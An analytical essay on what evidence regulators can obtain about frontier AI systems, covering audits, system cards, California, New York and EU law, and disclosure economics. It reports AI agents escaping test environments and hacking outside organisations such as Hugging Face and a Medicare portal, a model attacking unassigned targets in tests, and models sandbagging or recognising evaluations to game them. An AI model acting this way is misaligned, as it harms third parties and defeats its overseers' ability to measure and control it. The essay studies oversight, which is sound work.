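# What evidence regulators can obtain about frontier AI systems from developers and auditors

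## What regulators need to know about a frontier AI system, and who knows it

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools and safeguards around it. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A regulator is a public body that can demand information from developers or impose duties on them. An auditor is an outside person or body that checks a developer's systems, claims or practices. Many auditors call themselves evaluators or assessors, but the choice of term matters little.

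The developer is the first to know most of what a regulator would want to know about a frontier AI system. The regulator learns it when the developer reports it or an auditor finds it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, when AI companies were publishing ethics principles and outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. They asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could be false and that evidence can count for or against. Because a company has doubtful incentives when it reports on itself, they also proposed third-party auditing, in which an outsider would get secure access to private information and check whether the company's claims were accurate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely on public information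 and publicly available products.

### Why the developer knows more

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and much of this information never leaves the company. Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge, about biological threats for instance, out of a model by filtering its training data, so an auditor who doesn't know what the data contained has a harder time judging what the model may have learned.

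Regulators at least know that a public product exists, but developers also use some models only inside the company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator cannot independently find out which of these internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The regulator may need to know how much computing power went into training to show that a law covers a company, but it may have no power to demand that figure until it has shown this.

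There are decent reasons for some of the secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. But regulators and competitors often want the same facts. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of past dealings between laboratories and evaluators said that what a laboratory counts as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

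However, developers sometimes have information about their systems without recognizing what it shows. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that act over many steps with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the order of events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's technical report, as described in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026), shows that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. If a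 regulator had asked OpenAI in early July whether this was happening, the company might well have given a sincere but wrong answer.

### Five kinds of fact

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) sorts evaluations into those that measure what a system can do, those that look for bad behaviour and those that examine a company's safety protocols. Regulators need slightly finer categories, because different people hold the facts in different forms.

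Regulators need to know what a model can do, for example whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The evidence consists of test scores and the questions, prompts, scoring rules and logs behind them, all of which the developer has. Outsiders with ordinary accounts can also run their own tests, so capability is probably the kind of fact most accessible to them. But the public version of a model may refuse a dangerous request, which hides whether it could have complied. Brundage and colleagues' 2026 list of useful kinds of access therefore includes a version of the model with few safety measures, which only the developer can supply.

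A model's tendencies are harder to establish than its abilities, because one success proves an ability, while a tendency is a rate that depends on the setting. The evidence comes from transcripts, which record what a model did in a run and sometimes include its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out as it works. The developer has transcripts from training, testing and use, and an auditor has those from its own tests, but neither has transcripts from situations that nobody has tried yet. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. There may therefore be no one, inside the company or out, who fully knows how a model tends to behave.

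Regulators also need to know whether a system's safeguards work. Outsiders can attack a public product and see what gets through, but they cannot see the monitoring behind it, such as which alerts went off last month and what the staff did about them. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to share some of these records with Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will see flagged behaviours and records of interventions so that it can judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a model that did this. Users also have some evidence, such as complaints and bug reports, but these usually go to the developer.

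Whether a company follows its own rules depends on what its people do, which access to the model cannot show. The evidence is in approval emails, escalation threads, board minutes, logs of decisions and computing use, and employees' memories. Auditors obtain it by reading the records and interviewing employees. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors rarely examine company practices and concentrate on the models. The researchers also see whistleblower protection as a complement to auditing, since an employee can take such facts to a government agency without waiting for an auditor to ask.

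Finally, a regulator may need to know what happened in a particular incident. The developer is not the only source for this, because the victim also keeps logs. Hugging Face wrote its own technical account of the July breach (Fortune, 2026). The developer's records were far larger. Three researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted and about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data, and that the volume forced the investigators to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the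 investigators also could not query the main model involved in the breach. This is a serious limit because transcripts show what agents did much better than they show what in their training led them to do it. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

### Disclosure, audits and access

Disclosure is information that a developer gives to the public or to a regulator, by choice or under a legal duty. Its most familiar form is the system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. In an audit, a qualified outsider systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide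 the work of an audit into designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. They call collecting evidence a perennial problem because the auditor needs information that the audited company controls. An audit therefore reduces the developer's information advantage but does not eliminate it.

How much an auditor can learn depends a good deal on access. With black-box access, an auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the chain of thought or the raw scores from which the model picks its next word. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model responds) and the model's internal activity as it runs. Goyal and colleagues treat the three as ranges on one spectrum, which runs from the model's output inwards through its layers.

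Brundage and colleagues grade audits by assurance level, which is roughly how little an audit relies on the developer's word. They found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Some have since been given more access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, aiming to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. OpenAI promised something similar, but its pilot programme looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

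OpenAI's assessors may receive checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at particular moments in its training. A test result applies to the checkpoint that the tester ran, and the developer may have trained the model further since then.

In economics, hard evidence is evidence that someone can show only if certain facts hold. "Our agent is safe" is a bare statement, which the maker of a dangerous agent can write just as easily. A checkpoint that outsiders can run is much harder evidence about how that checkpoint behaves. Much of what regulators receive falls in between. For example, a genuine transcript shows that a certain run took place, but not how many other runs the developer looked through before choosing it.

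### The claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its agent takes a forbidden action, reaching any computer outside its assigned workspace, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. A run is one task from start to finish. The regulator must decide whether to believe the claim. Some auditors want to test claims like this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, proposes evaluations that aim to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

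The claim is verifiable in the sense of the 2020 report, provided that the developer specifies the checkpoint, the tasks and whether the safeguards were on, since the rate could differ with each. The claim is about a tendency, but it also depends on the other kinds of fact. An agent may have a low rate because a monitor blocks it, or because it lacks the skill to get out, in which case the next, more skilled version may have a higher rate. The count is also reliable only if staff log every violation. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is not obviously small, either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July 2026 experiments, according to METR, and 20,000 runs at that rate would produce about 20 forbidden actions.

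Getting evidence can take money, time and expertise, and can require disclosing secrets. Suppose the auditor does 100 independent runs and sees no forbidden action. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 100, ten times what the developer claims, would still pass all 100 runs about 37 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 runs without a violation (0.999^2,995 is just below 0.05). Long agent runs are expensive to do and to read. METR estimates that its six-day investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which it received free.

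Evidence is manipulable when someone can change what it appears to show without changing the underlying fact. The developer in the example could choose easy tasks, or run 10,000 and hand over the best 3,000. Goyal and colleagues simulated a cruder trick, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. In their experiments on small classifiers, access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting this. The model can also distort the evidence without the developer's involvement. It may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which researchers call evaluation awareness, or deliberately underperform on a test of ability, which they call sandbagging. A developer could therefore hand over every log in good faith and still pass on a false rate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure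 can in principle remove a company's secrecy, but loses most of its effectiveness once the system itself can game evaluations.

Evidence is sequential when it arrives in pieces and each piece affects what people ask for next, or when they stop asking. The METR investigation benefited from working this way. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises. In their first report, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the datasets together, so they came back for two more days. They noted gaps in the data in their second report, and received a fuller set of transcripts on a third visit. Sequential evidence can mislead, though, when the party that decides when to stop has a stake in the answer. A developer that has counted 3 forbidden actions in 2,900 runs has a measured rate just above 1 in 1,000. If the next 200 runs are clean, the rate falls just below that, and the developer can stop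 there and publish. The system also keeps changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

Evidence is reproducible if another party can generate it again from a preserved system and a stated procedure. For example, an auditor can repeat the test behind the 1-in-1,000 claim if the developer has kept the checkpoint, the task list and the safeguards as they were during the test. One-off evidence comes from an event or state that nobody can recreate, so others can only authenticate the record of it. For the July breach, the record investigators have consists of the messages, the transcripts and the logs at Hugging Face.

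## What developers publish and what the law can make them hand over

A developer that wants regulators to believe a figure like "fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs" will probably publish it in a system card. Developers began publishing these cards voluntarily. California now requires a report with every new frontier model and accepts a system card as that report, so one card can contain both voluntary and required disclosures.

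### The claims in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, opens with a summary of the company's findings. Readers can check some of these claims much more fully than others.

Anthropic writes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, its most capable model on general release. This is the best supported claim, because a card gives test scores and anyone with an account can run public benchmarks on both models. It still involves some judgment about how much each test counts, because Opus 5 is ahead of Fable 5 on some evaluations, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 5*.

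Anthropic also writes that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties, meaning new signs that the model might act against the intentions of its developer or users. For claims like this, developers' cards typically give the kinds of test, the scores and a few excerpts, but not the full transcripts. Readers therefore can't check whether the scorer missed something or whether the model detected that it was being tested.

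The summary also repeats an earlier assessment that Fable 5 poses "very low alignment risk". This is a judgment with evidence behind it, but "very low" is not a rate, and it is hard to say what test result would show it was wrong.

Anthropic uses the judgment about Fable 5 to support its case for Opus 5. It did something similar for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it was no more capable than a model the company had already assessed. This approach is reasonable for abilities, since a weaker model probably can't do what a stronger one couldn't. But it doesn't work for tendencies, because a less capable model can behave worse. The case for Opus 5 therefore depends heavily on the claim about alignment properties, and readers mostly cannot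 see the data behind that claim.

The LessWrong critic argues that the Opus 4.8 card is sometimes more reassuring than the evidence supports, because the behavioural measures may not capture what they are meant to, the model may recognise tests, and the AI judges that grade it are similar models. The critic does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

A developer can also change what a verdict means. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz describes a change in Anthropic's threshold for help with new biological or chemical weapons. The old threshold was whether a model could significantly help people who wanted to make them. The new one is whether it could replace scarce, world-leading experts, which is harder to meet. Anthropic called this a revision in its safety policy but a clarification in the system card. A regulator who compared only the verdicts in successive cards would miss the change.

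Regulators also need to know which version of a product a claim is about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company released with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1's refusals of dangerous requests would be weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 also refuses them.

In 2026 Anthropic also began publishing separate Risk Reports, which analyse a few catastrophic risks in more depth. It expects to issue them every three to six months, a schedule it chose and can change.

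### What California and New York require

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none can comply by reporting that.

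Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries give the state some information about systems the public doesn't know about. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

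A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The ban on false statements exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Suppose the rate of 1 in 1,000 concerns a catastrophic risk and turns out to be wrong. The developer would be liable if staff had hidden violations, but it might not be if the monitoring system had failed to notice them.

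The Office would have trouble finding out which of these had happened, because SB 53 gives it no power to demand the logs behind a summary or to run the model. Developers may also cut trade secrets and security details from what they publish, although they must describe and justify the cuts and keep the full text for five years. Employees can supply some of the missing information, since the act protects those who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the Attorney General.

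According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators lowered the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also dropped a requirement in an earlier Assembly version for annual outside audits starting in 2030.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Alex Bores, who wrote it, built on SB 53, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the main terms when she signed it in December 2025. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates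 an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report on them each year. New York will therefore learn of incidents sooner than California, and may have more staff able to interpret the reports.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more ways to get the information behind a summary. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation. Article 55 also requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

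Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026). Those that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, a safety framework and a report on each model. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days, and the deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must also describe who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. This should help a regulator check whether a company follows its own rules, because it shows whose records to ask for.

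Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model and request access to it through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU.

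To check the claim of 1 in 1,000, the Commission could therefore ask for the task list and the logs of every run, including any that the developer left out, if they are relevant to compliance. If that didn't settle the matter, it could ask to run the checkpoint. A developer that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

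It is unclear how far the Commission's power to interview company staff extends. According to the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), the Commission reserves the right to interview staff during investigations. Mondaq places the powers to interview people and inspect premises in the rules for AI systems that the Office supervises, rather than in those for the underlying models, so the powers may not cover a model that exists only inside a laboratory.

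### The first European requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and used them that month to send its first requests for information. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

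One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding. But Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company has no duty to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. Mondaq's account of Article 101 suggests, however, that model providers can be fined for ignoring a request.

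Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office wrote to both companies about the summer's hacking incidents. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models broke into three outside organisations during tests. The Office reportedly found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. If so, voluntary disclosure gave the regulator less than it needed, even in a high-profile case.

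The companies may be able to contest the requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. One likely ground is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the exemption does apply, the Commission's powers would be weakest over unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

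### Subpoenas and lawsuits in the United States

American officials have mostly relied on general powers that predate AI. In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed on 24 August with a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence.

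California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. Even so, a regulator can learn much more about how often such failures happen from this count than from an account of a single breach.

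Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He seeks $2,500 for each violation he can prove, court orders, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

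No court has ruled on California's allegations. The state alleges that the true extent of the violations is still unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). So, at least in the state's view, several months of public reports and a subpoena had not revealed enough. The lawsuit may bring out more, since each side in a civil case can demand documents and testimony from the other before trial.

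The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law across the United States, is also investigating. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, but it has not published findings from this inquiry. In investigations like these, officials can obtain internal emails and logs that SB 53 does not require companies to disclose. But the investigations usually start after something has gone wrong, and officials need to know enough to ask for the right records.

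### Testing by agreement

Governments can also learn about models by testing them with the developer's consent. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this under voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Hatheway accepts that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous, but she objects that it concentrates on national security and depends on the companies it tests, and that a review with no consequences is not real oversight.

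The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Its tests of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, show how much evidence this can produce. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the Institute tested a version with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

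This is close to the kind of evidence that would test the claim of 1 in 1,000. The results show what the public product's filters have to stop, though they don't give the rate with those filters on. The state would not have obtained these results under SB 53, because the law doesn't give it access to models.

When testing depends on agreement, the developer can refuse, and the terms may also be secret. Semafor reported that in August 2026 the Trump administration told a handful of companies that it would not publish its new framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Some in the industry worried that other companies would stay away because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Secrecy also makes a completed review less useful as evidence for anyone else.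 If a developer announces that its model has been reviewed, a state regulator can't tell what the government tested or what would have counted as a failure.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, according to Goyal and colleagues. The act requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or bodily injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The breach was of a technology company's servers and caused none of these harms.

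The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This part is more arguable than Goyal and colleagues' short account suggests. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, and such a test is not obviously designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. But a regulator would need to read the transcripts to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and SB 53 gives the state no right to those transcripts, so in practice the developer first decides whether an incident counts.

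OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about the summer's incidents before they told the public, Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Australia had to wait longer. In June 2026, OpenAI's models gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the delay between August and September, because such deadlines normally start when the developer discovers the incident. SB 53's deadline would probably not have shortened that delay, since it applies only to critical safety incidents and requires a report to California, not to the victim. To shorten the delay between June and August, a law would have to require developers to look for such incidents.

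OpenAI now supports such a duty. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That description seems to fit both the Hugging Face and the Medicare cases.

### How wide the duties should be

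There are good arguments for keeping the duties narrow. Anthropic's two reasons for secrecy, misuse and commercial sensitivity, also apply to incident reports. Broad duties also take up companies' staff time and can overwhelm a small office with reports of minor failures. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and gather evidence for later rules, without halting development of a technology that many people consider economically and scientifically important.

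The concern about secrets is a better argument for restricting who reads a report than for keeping it from the regulator. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires the Office to limit access to reports on internal use. Reporting also appears to take little work. An incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and a note on whether it involved internal use. Filing one for each of OpenAI's 80 or so cases would have been trivial for a company of its size.

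A more serious problem is that a company required to report the incidents it discovers has a reason not to look for them. Widening the definition of an incident would give it more reason not to look, unless the law also required monitoring. OpenAI's proposal is useful for this reason, but a regulator would still need a way to check that the monitoring worked.

Narrow duties also make it harder to gather the evidence Brookings has in mind for later rules. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If Goyal and colleagues are right about the definition, the first summary could leave out the Hugging Face breach. California's Department of Technology must also recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the act applies to, but this duty does not cover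 the definition of a critical safety incident.

The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois safety laws do not seem to think the laws are enough. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so in September 2026 they asked the leading companies to negotiate an independently verified pact on the pace of development.

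## What can be inferred when a developer chooses what to show

Where the law doesn't require disclosure, regulators must rely on what developers choose to show them. Economists have studied a similar problem since around 1980, usually using the case of a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. Their first answer was surprisingly optimistic, and much of the later work explains why it often fails.

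### Why silence can be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may withhold information but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. So the seller does best by stating the true number.

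The same reasoning applies to a developer with a safety score. Suppose a standard test gives every model a 9 (safe), a 5 or a 1 (dangerous), with equal probability. The developer can publish the true score or stay silent, and it wants the regulator's estimate to be as high as possible. If every developer stayed silent, the regulator's best estimate would be the average, 5. A developer with a 9 would then gain by publishing. Once developers with a 9 publish, the silent ones all have a 5 or a 1, and the regulator's estimate for them falls to 3. Now a developer with a 5 gains by publishing too. Only developers with a 1 are left, so the regulator can infer a score of 1 from silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

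Milgrom (1981) generalized the argument in *Good News and Bad News*, and he mentions a regulated firm and its regulator as one case. In his model, a seller has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Milgrom proved that if the buyer always acts on a reasonable reading of the report, the seller ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

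If this held for AI, a law against lying would be enough without a duty to disclose. It may roughly hold for popular benchmarks, because customers know that any developer can run them, so a missing score looks suspicious.

But Grossman's argument depends on claims being easy to check. He points out that patients can't verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because "best" is too vague. Anthropic's claim of "very low alignment risk" has much the same problem. For such cases Grossman suggests warranties. A lawyer who can't prove her skill can offer to charge much less if she loses. Similarly, a developer could promise to compensate anyone its agents harm, and a refusal to promise full compensation would be a bad sign. This only works if people can see when the product has failed and the company can afford to pay, so it wouldn't cover break-ins that nobody noticed or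 the worst catastrophes, which no company could pay for.

Regulators also have limited time to read. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data, and found an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable pieces. The buyer then assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst piece shown. Suppose a system card reports scores of 9, 8 and 8 from 3 of 20 comparable tests. The reader should assume that the other 17 scores are 8 or lower, and some may be much lower. However, the reader can only infer this if they know that there were 20 tests, and a developer can hide that number by repeating tests without saying so.

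### Developers that have nothing to show

Unravelling also depends on the regulator knowing that the developer has a score. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model could, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. In the explanation that Dye and several later economists modelled, a silent manager may have no information. Sellers with sufficiently bad news can therefore hide among sellers with no news, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains.

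Suppose that half of all developers have no test result, for reasons unrelated to how safe their models are. The other half have a 9, a 5 or a 1 as before, so each score belongs to one sixth of all developers. The 9s and 5s publish. The silent group consists of the developers with no result, whose models average 5, and the developers with a 1. The regulator's estimate for this group is

(1/2 × 5 + 1/6 × 1) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 4.

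A developer with a 5 still prefers to publish, because the estimate for a silent developer is 4. But a developer with a 1 gains three points by staying silent, so unravelling stops there. The regulator can't fix this by treating silence as an admission, because three quarters of the silent developers have no result to disclose. The riskiest developers gain less from silence when fewer developers lack a result. If only one developer in ten lacked one, the estimate for silence would be 2.

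Developers can often choose whether to test at all. If testing is cheap and a developer can hide a bad score, it has a reason to test. Suppose the score is equally likely to be 9, 5 or 1, and a regulator that sees no score estimates 4. A developer that tests would publish a 9 or a 5 and hide a 1, so the regulator's estimate would average (9 + 5 + 4) ÷ 3 = 6, compared with 4 if the developer doesn't test.

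But suppose the regulator allows the release of any model whose estimate is at least 4. An untested model already passes, so testing costs the developer money and gains it nothing. A bad result can also do real damage, because an employee may report it or a court may order the developer to hand it over. The developer would also find it hard to claim good faith, a defence under California's SB 53, for a reassuring statement that its own test had contradicted.

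A law that made developers publish every result, without making them test, could make this worse. Silence would then mean that the developer hadn't tested, so the regulator would estimate 5. A developer that tested and had to publish would also get 5 on average, so it would gain nothing to offset the cost of the test. Duties to report incidents have the same problem. If developers had a good idea of the result before testing, those confident in their models might still test and publish, and regulators could then think somewhat worse of the rest.

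If developers have a duty to run a test, a developer's silence can no longer be explained by its not having run it. When the regulator knows that every developer has run the test, it can again infer the worst score, a 1, from silence, and developers with better scores will publish even if nobody makes them. The duty has to specify the test, because otherwise a developer can comply with one that is too weak to find anything. SB 53 only partly solves this problem because it lets large developers choose how they assess risks, so a developer may still have no result on the particular question a regulator cares about.

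Even a well-specified duty wouldn't help much if the developer had the evidence but didn't understand it, as seems to have happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. Grossman and Milgrom both assume that the seller knows what he is selling, and AI developers probably violate this assumption more seriously than any other.

### Other innocent reasons for silence

Dye's paper excludes what he calls proprietary information, which could change a company's future earnings if disclosed. AI developers have a lot of it, which gives them another reason to stay silent. Suppose publishing a score reveals secrets worth three points to the developer. A developer with a 9 still publishes, since 9 − 3 = 6 is better than being in the silent group. A developer with a 5 would be left with 2, so it stays silent alongside the 1s. The regulator then estimates 3 for both and can't tell the mediocre models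 from the dangerous ones.

Confidential reporting can restart unravelling. If showing the score only to the regulator lowers the developer's loss from disclosure below two points, developers with a score of 5 will disclose it.

Developers also have several audiences, who may disagree about what counts as good news. Milgrom calls one piece of news more favourable than another if it leads to a higher estimate of quality whatever the reader believed before. Hacking results can't be ranked this way for all audiences, because a high score for finding flaws in software may attract a security company but worry a regulator. If a developer doesn't publish its hacking results, the regulator doesn't know which audience the developer had in mind.

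A sceptical buyer can pay less, but a regulator may have no comparable response. Under SB 53, for example, a vague summary may leave officials suspicious without giving them grounds for a penalty, and the developer then has little reason to be more precise.

### When no rule can tell two models apart

Besides interpreting what one developer shows it, the regulator could set up fines and rewards and hear from an auditor. Economists say that a rule implements an outcome if it produces that outcome in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of behaviour in which no party gains by changing its own part alone. Fining the developer and the auditor whenever their reports disagreed would not implement truthful reporting, because it would be an equilibrium for both to tell the same lie as well as for both to tell the truth.

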